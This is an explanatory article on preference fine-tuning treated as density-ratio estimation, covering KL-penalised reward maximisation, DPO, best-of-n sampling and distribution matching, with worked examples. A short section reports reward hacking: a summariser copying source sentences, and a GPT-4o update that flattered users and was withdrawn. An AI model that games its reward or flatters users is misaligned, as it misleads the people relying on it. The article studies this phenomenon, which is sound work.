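# Preference fine-tuning as density-ratio estimation: how tuning reweights a base model, and where the estimate fails

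## Language models as distributions, and what preference tuning changes

Preference tuning, or preference fine-tuning, is a stage in the training of a language model. Developers collect human judgements about which responses are better and adjust the model so that it gives such responses more often. The model they start from already writes fluent text and already gives some probability, often a tiny one, to the responses they want. Tuning raises some of those probabilities and lowers others. The factor by which a response's probability changes is a density ratio, a quantity that statisticians have estimated from samples since the 1990s for purposes that had nothing to do with chatbots. ("Density" is a leftover from continuous data. For text, read "probability".)

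### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one of them, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y of three tokens,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂).

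If the three factors are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09. The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In preference tuning, the action is usually the whole response.

A language model has far too many possible responses to enumerate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the first work to tune language models this way, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, for one task, continuations of 24 tokens, which gives roughly 10¹¹³ possible continuations. Computing the probability of any one of them takes little compute, since we only need to run the model over its tokens and multiply the probability of each token given those before it. But we have to estimate averages over all continuations from samples, because there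 are too many to sum over.

### From pretraining to preference tuning

Developers first train the model to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. Lambert puts the total at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more in *Lecture 1* of his course. The resulting pretrained model continues text. Given the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

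Instruction tuning comes next. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it now trains on prompts paired with good responses, so it learns to answer prompts. Preference tuning follows, and it uses judgements about responses instead of responses to imitate. Tülu 3 405B, which was built from the same Llama model and went through these later stages, completed the fragment with a sentence about Bush, mentioned his two terms and stopped.

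Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the training recipe has grown. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 instruction examples, then about 31,000 prompts in the final stage. Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, and added reinforcement learning on prompts whose answers a program can check. By 2026, several developers were training around ten specialist models and merging their skills into one. The three-stage sequence is therefore a simplification, but preference tuning still turns one distribution over responses into another.

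Here, "base model" means the model that preference tuning starts from. It has normally been instruction-tuned already, although many authors use the term only for the pretrained model. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the base model, called the reference policy π_ref, and measure the tuned model's distance from that copy.

### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

Preference data come as pairs or as single labelled responses. For a pair, a person (or, often now, another AI model) sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. One of Lambert's examples is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The preferred response names Rayleigh scattering, while the rejected one attributes the colour to light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Single responses carry a label such as "good" or "bad". *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) points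 out that single labelled responses are often easier to collect than pairs, because they can come from people's ordinary use of a product.

Both kinds are noisy. When Ziegler and his co-authors picked the best of four responses themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The data also reflect the preferences of particular annotators. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) defines "true human preference" as the distribution of preferred responses that an annotator's choices produce, and does not claim that all humans share it.

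The usual way to turn noisy choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a score r and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of one means 73% and a gap of two means 88%. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts and can't be determined from comparisons alone. Bradley–Terry also assumes that scores can describe people's preferences, which may be false. If labellers mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits their choices.

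A reward model is a network that learns such scores. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces one number r(x, y) for a prompt and response, and train it on the comparisons to minimise

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is near zero when the preferred response scores far higher, and it grows as the order reverses.

### The density ratio and two ways to average it

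Take the question about the sky and pretend that only two responses exist, the precise one and the vague one. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The density ratio of the tuned model to the reference policy,

w(x, y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

is then 3 for the precise response and 0.5 for the vague one. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives back the tuned probabilities. This is reweighting, and if the factors do not happen to produce probabilities that sum to one, a final rescaling makes them do so.

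For a longer response, w is a product of token ratios, so small changes compound. Raising the probability of each of 100 tokens by 5% makes the whole response about 130 times as likely. The logarithm of w is easier to handle because it is a sum with one term per token. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces this property through fields from molecular simulation to climate science.

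KL divergence is the average of log w over the tuned model's responses. In the example it is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 0.5, or about 0.38 with natural logarithms. Chi-squared divergence is the average of w² over the reference policy's responses, minus one, which here is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 − 1 = 1. Both are zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

The KL and chi-squared divergences differ widely when tuning promotes a response the reference policy almost never produced. Suppose the precise response had a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and 0.1 after tuning, a ratio of 100. The KL divergence is 0.37, about the same as in the previous example, but the chi-squared divergence is 9.8.

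### Reward minus a penalty

Once they have a reward model, developers train the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where E is the average over prompts from a dataset and responses from the model in training. The number β sets the price of leaving the reference policy, and a larger β keeps the tuned model closer. For a single response, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β log w from the reward. With β at 0.1, a response that has become 100 times as likely costs 0.46 points of reward. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, software usually spreads this penalty across the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the end.

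Ziegler and colleagues penalised the tuned model for moving away from the original because they had trained their reward model on the original model's responses, and its scores became less reliable as the tuned model's responses diverged from those. The penalty also kept the text coherent in tasks where labellers judged only style.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a reason for the KL penalty that would hold even if the reward were perfect. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among exact ties, even when many other responses are good. The penalty makes the optimum a reweighted version of the reference policy instead. Direct preference optimisation uses this fact to avoid a separate reward model.

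### Three ratios that are easy to confuse

Papers on preference tuning use "density ratio", "importance ratio" or just "ratio" for several quantities. The two-response example shows how much these quantities can differ.

Suppose labellers judge 1,000 responses from the reference policy, 200 precise and 800 vague. They mark 120 of the precise responses and 80 of the vague ones as good, and the rest as bad. Precise responses then make up 60% of the good pile and 10% of the bad pile, so their ratio of preferred to dispreferred data is 6. A tuned model that reproduced the good pile exactly would produce precise responses only 3 times as often as the reference policy, because the reference policy's output is a mixture of both piles. Higuchi and Suzuki use both ratios and convert one into the other, so the two are easy to confuse.

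Another ratio compares the current policy with the policy that generated the data. Reinforcement learning software often samples a batch of responses and then makes several updates on it, so the model moves away from the version that generated the batch. If the precise response had probability 0.5 at sampling time and has 0.6 now, this ratio is 1.2. The objective of GRPO, a common algorithm, includes a version of this ratio for each token, clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε (*Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Sampling a new batch from the current model resets the ratio to 1, however far the model has moved from the reference policy.

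| Ratio | Precise response | Vague response |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model over reference policy | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |
| Preferred over dispreferred data | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 | 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44 |
| Current policy over sampling policy | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 |

The distinction matters more now because recent recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the KL penalty toward a reference policy and instead limit drift from the sampling policy, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*. These recipes keep each update small but set no explicit limit on how far the model moves in total. It is best to reserve the unqualified term "density ratio" for the tuned model over the reference policy.

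### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The reward model's score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, the quality the designers want, which no one has a formula for. The two can differ because the reward model mispredicts what labellers would choose, or because labellers choose things the designers do not want. Ziegler and colleagues suspected the second cause when their summariser began copying whole sentences from the source text. Some of their labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and labellers preferred the copied summaries even to human-written reference summaries.

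Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model can earn higher proxy rewards on new prompts too, but higher rewards no longer mean better responses. Researchers often measure how far optimisation has gone by the KL divergence from the starting distribution, as in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

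Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy by exploiting its errors. Flattery is one example. If labellers favour agreeable responses a little too often, agreeing with the user becomes an easy way to score well. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything a user wrote, including one user's feeling of being both "god" and a "prophet". The company withdrew the update three days later. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that the company's metrics had looked good for the training run.

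### Where density-ratio estimation comes from

Density-ratio estimation developed to handle mismatches between training and test data. For example, engineers might train an image classifier on studio photographs and then use it on street scenes. The right label for a given image stays the same, but the mix of images changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. One remedy is to weight each training image by its probability under the test distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution, so that images typical of street scenes count for more. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, addressed the problem that these weights are unknown and must be estimated from samples of the two distributions.

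The obvious method, estimating the two densities separately and dividing, tends to work poorly when the data have many dimensions. Even one density is hard to estimate in that case, and Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori add in *Density Ratio Estimation* that dividing by an estimated quantity can magnify the error. If the true denominator is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, an error of only 0.001 doubles the ratio.

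Direct methods estimate the ratio without estimating either density. One such method trains a classifier to tell which of the two sets a sample came from. If the sets are equally large and the classifier correctly gives a sample a 75% chance of coming from the numerator's set, the ratio at that sample is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing* (Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues, 2009) cites extensive experiments in which direct estimation was more accurate than estimating each density and then dividing, and *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes direct estimation as the prevailing approach. Direct estimation can be easier because a ratio can be simple even when both densities are complicated. If labellers cared only about length, the ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses would depend only on length, but modelling either density would require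 modelling all of written English.

Anyone with the reference policy's weights can compute its probability for any response, so one of the two distributions in the ratio is known. The other is the distribution that people would like the model to have, and comparisons and labels give only indirect evidence about it. Training a model toward that distribution, then dividing the trained model's probabilities by the reference policy's, gives an estimate of the ratio. Higuchi and Suzuki argue that the standard methods of preference tuning already do this, including the ones whose inventors thought of them as reinforcement learning.

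## How a KL penalty turns tuning into reweighting

The penalised objective, reward minus beta times KL divergence, has an exact solution. Among all possible distributions over responses, the one with the highest score is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Tuning multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. Higuchi and Suzuki mistakenly print the exponent with a minus sign, which would favour the responses with the lowest reward.

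### Deriving the formula

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The inner denominator adds up to Z over all responses, so it equals Z × π*(y). Substituting that and taking Z out of the sum gives

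J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Training does not change β log Z. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gave this proof. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the formula three years earlier without deriving it.

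The final equation also applies to real networks, which can't represent every distribution. For a real network, maximising the penalised reward means minimising KL(π ‖ π*) over the distributions it can represent.

Dividing π* by π_ref and taking logs gives the density ratio:

log w(x, y) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with calculus, setting the derivative of the objective to zero subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum, r − β log w then has the same value for every response. If one response had a higher value than the others, moving a little probability to it would raise the objective.

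Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. But Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not π*, so it doesn't matter here that pairwise comparisons can't determine that constant.

### Four responses at three values of beta

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.099 and 0.001, and the reward model gives them proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 4, which may differ from their true rewards. With β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.600, 0.815, 0.732 and 0.055, which add up to a Z of 2.20. Dividing by 2.20 gives the third column of figures below.

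| | Proxy reward | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 27.3% | 5.4% | 0.007% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 37.0% | 19.8% | 0.18% |
| C | 2 | 9.9% | 33.2% | 48.2% | 3.2% |
| D | 4 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 26.6% | 96.6% |
| Density ratio of D | | 1 | 24.8 | 266 | 966 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.34 | 2.04 | 6.59 |

D has by far the highest reward, but at a beta of 1 it is the least likely response because the reference policy gives it so little probability. At 0.25, D has nearly all the probability. The change is abrupt because beta is inside an exponent. C is 99 times as likely as D under the reference policy, and tuning multiplies D's odds relative to C by exp(2/β), which is 7.4 at a beta of 1, 55 at 0.5 and 2,981 at 0.25. D overtakes C once beta drops below about 0.44. As beta falls, C's probability rises fivefold and then falls sharply, although its reward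 never changes.

These are the probabilities at the optimum, and training may stop elsewhere. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a given KL divergence. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) identifies a more serious problem. When the penalty is weak enough to permit a large improvement, a basic policy-gradient algorithm can lower the probability of the best responses during training, and the penalty strongly counteracts this only after those probabilities have fallen exponentially. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separately adjustable probability for each response, so the problem can occur even without sampling noise or interference between responses.

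### The reference policy as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. In their paper on KL penalties and Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior.

If rewards are never positive, exp(r) is never more than 1, so it can be used as the probability that a yes-or-no variable, "optimality", is yes for a given response. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then exp(r) is the probability that it is inoffensive, and the posterior is what the reference policy would write given that the result is inoffensive.

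The four responses fit this scheme once we subtract 4 from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged. At β = 1, the chances of a yes become 1.8% for A, 5.0% for B, 13.5% for C and 100% for D. If we draw responses from the reference policy and keep each with its own chance of a yes, we keep about 4% of draws, and the four responses appear among them in exactly the proportions of the β = 1 column. At β = 0.25, we keep only about one draw in 966. This procedure is a form of rejection sampling. It produces the optimally tuned model's responses without any training, but it discards many samples.

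Training avoids that computation by searching for a network whose distribution is close to the posterior, a method called variational inference. When beta is 1, the penalised reward is a lower bound on the log probability of a yes, and the gap between them is KL(π ‖ π*). Raising the bound therefore moves the model toward the posterior.

For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit of this view is that it separates two kinds of failure. Developers can choose a bad target, or choose a good one and approximate it badly. In principle, they could check the target by rejection sampling before training.

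### Distribution collapse

Without the penalty, the best policy for the four responses is to give D every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and exploring every response during training would not prevent it. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent and more repetitive.

Collapse is less obviously bad than it sounds. If D is the best response, a model may have no reason to give any other. Korbak and colleagues concede that a user of a translation system may want only the single best output. They answer that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that procedures that use the whole distribution often beat the single most likely output. This is a good answer for a model of text, but a weaker one for an agent choosing an action, where we usually want the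 best action. And if variety has value, designers could reward it directly instead of relying on the variety in the reference policy.

Lowering beta has a different effect when many responses tie for the top reward, as they do when a program marks answers right or wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that π* then approaches the reference policy with the wrong answers removed. Suppose C and D are correct (reward 1) and A and B are wrong (reward 0). As beta shrinks, C's probability approaches 99% and D's approaches 1%, which preserves their original odds. When beta is exactly zero, all mixtures of C and D score equally well, so the objective no longer determines their odds.

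A real network can seldom match that filtered distribution, and the approximation it learns can collapse again. Dymetman compares two candidate models on a toy problem with three correct responses. The first is right 93% of the time and spreads probability over the correct responses in the same proportions as the reference policy. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. When beta is below about 0.06, the second scores higher on the penalised objective, because its five-point advantage in accuracy outweighs the penalty for its larger KL divergence.

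### What the evidence is evidence of

In ordinary uses of Bayes' rule, the evidence is something observed, such as a positive medical test, and the likelihood comes from knowing how often each condition produces it. Korbak and colleagues instead use as evidence the event that a response is "optimal", which nobody observes, and define its probability from the reward. The posterior can therefore be no more meaningful than the reward model. The researchers acknowledge this limit, noting that labellers in two well-known projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, which makes it doubtful that a single true reward exists.

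Halving beta from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice, since exp(r/0.5) is exp(r) squared. The Bradley–Terry model offers a natural scale for beta. If the reward model is accurate, labellers prefer D to C with odds of 7.4 to 1, and at a beta of 1 tuning also multiplies the odds of D against C by 7.4. At 0.25 it multiplies them by 7.4 to the fourth power, as though four independent panels had delivered the same verdict. Developers pick beta by what works, and a Bayesian has no obvious reason to count one panel four times. Korbak and colleagues admit that their Bayesian view gives little guidance on such settings.

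Right-or-wrong rewards are an exception, because for them Dymetman can translate β into a target accuracy. The tuned model's log odds of being right equal the reference policy's plus 1/β. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% requires a β of 0.23, and raising it from 10% to 99% requires 0.15.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual objective itself lacks justification, since existing theory mostly proves that training converges to the objective's solution, not that the solution is desirable. The paper also argues that a penalty toward a starting point should normally fade as evidence accumulates. But the model collapses if beta shrinks to zero, and if beta stays fixed, the model remains tied to the reference policy however many comparisons people supply.

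The paper's alternative assumes that an ideal language model exists and that labellers' choices reflect its probabilities. The chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B is π_ideal(A)^γ / (π_ideal(A)^γ + π_ideal(B)^γ), where γ, usually set between 0 and 1, controls how sharply preferences follow probabilities. Rewards learned from such choices equal γ log π_ideal plus a constant. Recovering the ideal model requires adding γ times the tuned model's entropy (a measure of how spread out its responses are) to the objective. With that term, beta can fall to zero without the tuned model collapsing.

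On the four responses, the corrected objective with γ at 1 and beta at 0 gives D a probability of 83%, while the usual objective with beta at 1 gives it 2.5%. The results differ because the usual formula treats comparisons as measuring how far to adjust the reference policy, so D's initial rarity lowers its final probability. *Beyond RLHF* treats comparisons as direct measurements of the ideal probabilities, and rarity under the reference policy stops mattering once there is enough data.

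I find the second assumption hard to accept for text of varying length.

An ideal model might answer "Yes" one time in a hundred and give any particular detailed paragraph one time in 10²⁰, because there are so many good paragraphs. With γ = 0.1, labellers would then have to prefer "Yes" to that paragraph by about 63 to 1.

The correction has also made little practical difference so far. *Beyond RLHF* tested it on summarising Reddit posts with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries with human-written ones. The corrected objective won 84% of comparisons and the usual one won 82%, and results varied by about one point between training runs.

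### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also reweight a model without training it. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution that results. If no two responses have the same reward, the probability of returning y is

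F(y)ⁿ − F₋(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F₋(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference between F and F₋ is y's reference probability. Raising both to the power n can stretch that difference by a factor of n at most, so the density ratio never exceeds n.

With 16 draws, D's probability in the example rises from 0.1% to 1.6%, a ratio of 15.9, while C's reaches 80%. Raising D to 27%, its probability at a beta of 0.5, takes about 315 draws, and matching its probability at a beta of 0.25 takes about 3,400.

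Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses. Raising D's reward from 4 to 400 would change nothing, whereas under the exponential formula it would give D almost all the probability at any beta in the table. A reward model that greatly overrates one rare response therefore does limited damage for moderate n. Quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of their options, limit the damage in a similar way.

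Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers commonly treat as the exact value. For the four responses and 16 draws, the formula gives 1.84 and the true value is 1.62. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is improbable and n is small enough that repeated draws are rare, which is often the case for long texts.

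### Writing down the target first

In reward maximisation, the choice of reward and beta determines the target distribution π*. Researchers using distribution matching instead choose the target directly, then train a model to approximate it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) treats the choice of target and the method of approximation as separate decisions, and counts the exponential formula as one target among several.

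Some targets can't be expressed as a reward for single responses. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give the example of requiring that half of a model's texts mention women, which no individual text can satisfy or violate. *MaD-RL* (2026), from Meta, extends reinforcement learning to such cases by rewarding a model for matching chosen proportions of an attribute across its outputs.

The method of approximation matters because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Penalised reward maximisation minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), between the tuned model π and the target π*. This averages over the tuned model's own responses, so it barely penalises the model for missing a good response. Forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target's responses, so it heavily penalises omissions but only lightly penalises stray probability on poor responses.

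Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested this on formal mathematics. They used about 10,000 problems to train a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Their target was the starting model with all incorrect proofs removed. A setting called alpha moved the training objective between forward KL (near 0) and reverse KL (near 1).

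GRPO without a KL penalty made a single attempt much more likely to succeed, but the untuned model solved more of the 200 held-out problems once both models had 16 attempts at each. On one problem, the GRPO model produced the same proof all 16 times. The model tuned with alpha at 0.25 solved the most problems in 256 attempts and was still more accurate than the untuned model on a single attempt.

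With a plain KL penalty (beta of 0.1), GRPO made only three problems unsolvable within the sampling budget, the same number as with alpha at 0.25, but it improved fewer problems than GRPO without a penalty. The experiment covers one task and one model. Training was also unstable at low values of alpha until Kruszewski and colleagues capped the ratio of target to current probability that drives each update.

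Lambert argues that reverse KL may keep more of the model's older abilities, even if it loses variety among answers to one question. Supervised tuning minimises forward KL toward its training examples, and covering them all can take probability away from things the model already did well. Reinforcement learning instead works on responses the model already produces, so it can shift those and leave the rest alone.

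*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to the distribution among successful responses, so it does not penalise a model for abandoning unsuccessful ones. In its mathematics experiments, this gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes mode collapse and that a KL term can only counteract it. It divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward, and leaves the KL term to control how close the model stays to the reference policy.

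### Moving the ratio to another model

If tuning multiplies a model's probabilities by a ratio, we can try multiplying a different model's probabilities by the same ratio. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, did this with models of different sizes. For each next token they computed

log p(large pretrained) + log p(small tuned) − log p(small pretrained)

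and rescaled the results into probabilities. In their Llama 2 experiments the large model had 70 billion parameters and the small ones had 7 billion. No one had to tune the large model. Rescaling at every token is an approximation, because the exact formula would need one normaliser for whole responses.

One example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model has been trained to answer with a place but can't identify the right one. The large pretrained model encodes the facts but gives a lot of probability to his year of birth. The ratio of the small tuned model's probabilities to the small pretrained model's is higher for places than for years, so multiplying the large model's probabilities by this ratio makes the right city the most likely answer.

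The combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and a large tuned one, averaged over three model families and two sets of 256 prompts. Gains in helpfulness were smaller. GPT-4 scored the responses, and it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether a response contained a factual error. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements and judged GPT-4 correct in 77% of them.

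The arithmetic is least reliable for rare tokens. The weight can also be read as the large pretrained model's probability divided by the small one's, a ratio that can become very large when the small model's probability is close to zero. Mitchell and colleagues tried setting this ratio to 1 for tokens outside the small tuned model's most likely choices. The mildest version cut factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter versions raised them to about 0.35, so the fix is unproven.

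The ratio still works on another model, which is an empirical test of the reweighting view because the transfer could have failed. The formula alone can't fail, since any tuned model, whatever method produced it, is the optimum for some reward, namely β times its own log density ratio.

The log ratio can also serve as a reward for labelling new data. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored each response by the log of the ratio of its probability under a stronger model to its probability under a weaker one. It tested 221 pairs of models on RewardBench, which measures how often a scorer picks the better of two responses (guessing scores 50%). Pairs with a wider gap in quality generally gave better labels, and pairs with almost no gap did little better than chance.

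The pattern has exceptions. For one family of 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, the density ratio of the preference-tuned model to its instruction-tuned predecessor scored 77.2, while its ratio to the pretrained model, a wider gap, scored 71.9. Adding written instructions suited to each type of question raised the better ratio's score to 82.6, slightly above the 80.4 of a trained reward model of the same size. When Xu and colleagues asked the preference-tuned model to judge the responses directly, it scored 50.0, so the ratio contained information that was missing from the model's direct judgments.

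Xu and colleagues then used these labels to tune Llama 3 8B. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 22.9% to 40.7%, compared with 55.2% after tuning with labels from ArmoRM, a leading trained reward model. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the model tuned with density-ratio labels did better, scoring 37.4% against 30.6% with ArmoRM's labels. Length may explain some of this reversal, because the density-ratio labels led to responses about 35% longer and only the AlpacaEval results are corrected for length.

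## Estimating the ratio from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a language model on comparisons without training a separate reward model and without sampling responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log w(x, y) + β log Z(x).

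The optimal policy therefore determines the rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used β log w, computed from the model in training, as the reward, and adjusted the model until these implicit rewards predicted the labellers' choices.

### The loss for one pair

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels within each pair. What remains is

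P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(β × gap), with gap = log w(x, preferred) − log w(x, rejected).

The DPO loss is −log σ(β × gap), averaged over the dataset, where the gap is the log density ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This is logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a score. Here the score is β × gap, and the outcome is which response won. Because the score is computed from the language model's own probabilities, fitting the classifier also tunes the model.

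Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so every ratio is 1, every gap is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then produces the model from the blue-sky example, with a ratio of 3 for the precise response and 0.5 for the vague one. The gap is log 6, or 1.79. With β = 1, the model predicts that the precise response wins 86% of the time, and the loss is 0.15. With β = 0.1, the same gap gives a predicted win rate of only 54% and a loss of 0.61, so a model with a smaller β has to move much further from the reference to reach the same predicted win rate.

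Each gradient step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight β × (1 − σ(β × gap)). In the example with β = 1, this weight is 0.14. If the model ranked the two responses in the wrong order, with a gap of −1.79, the weight would be 0.86, about six times as large. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

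Replacing the reward with a log ratio loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward consistent with Bradley–Terry is equivalent to β log w for some policy, differing only by a constant for each prompt.

### What pairs identify

If Bradley–Terry holds and the network is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when

π(preferred) / π(rejected) = [π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected)] × (odds that labellers choose the preferred response)^(1/β).

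The equation fixes the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. In the earlier example with four responses, A to D, and β = 1, labellers prefer C to B with odds of 2.7 to 1, and the reference policy gives C a third of B's probability, so the tuned model should give C about 0.9 times B's probability. The optimal policy does this by giving C 33.2% and B 37.0%. But a model that gives C 9%, B 10% and A 80.9% has almost exactly the same loss on this pair. In that model, C's probability has fallen from 9.9%, even though labellers preferred it to B, and the probability taken from B has gone to A, the worst of the four.

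More comparisons would rule this out. Three pairs that link all four responses fix all the odds, and since probabilities sum to one, they also fix each probability. A real dataset has only a handful of the countless possible responses to each prompt, so where the freed probability goes depends on how the network generalises. In practice, the preferred response's own probability often falls.

Even when the odds are correct, the preferred response may also not be the more likely one. Labellers prefer D to C by 7.4 to 1, but the reference policy makes C 99 times as likely as D, so a perfect fit at β = 1 leaves C about 13 times as likely. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that DPO's loss controls how often tuning raises the preferred response's odds relative to the reference policy. They do not treat this as a measure of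 response quality. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the tuned policy is guaranteed to rank a pair correctly if the reference policy already does and the pair's loss is 0.6 or less, so the guarantee covers only pairs that needed no reordering.

### Bregman preference optimisation

Logistic regression is one of several ways to estimate a ratio. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, asked whether the others would tune a model better. They describe preference tuning as matching two ratios for each pair. The data's ratio is the odds against the choice that the labeller made,

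R_data = P(rejected beats preferred) / P(preferred beats rejected),

and the model's ratio is R = exp(−β × gap), which is 1/6 for the blue-sky pair at β = 1. If the two ratios agree for every possible pair, the model is the optimal policy.

To measure the mismatch, Kim and colleagues use a Bregman divergence. Take a convex function h, draw its tangent at R, and measure how far h lies above that tangent at R_data:

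h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R) × (R_data − R).

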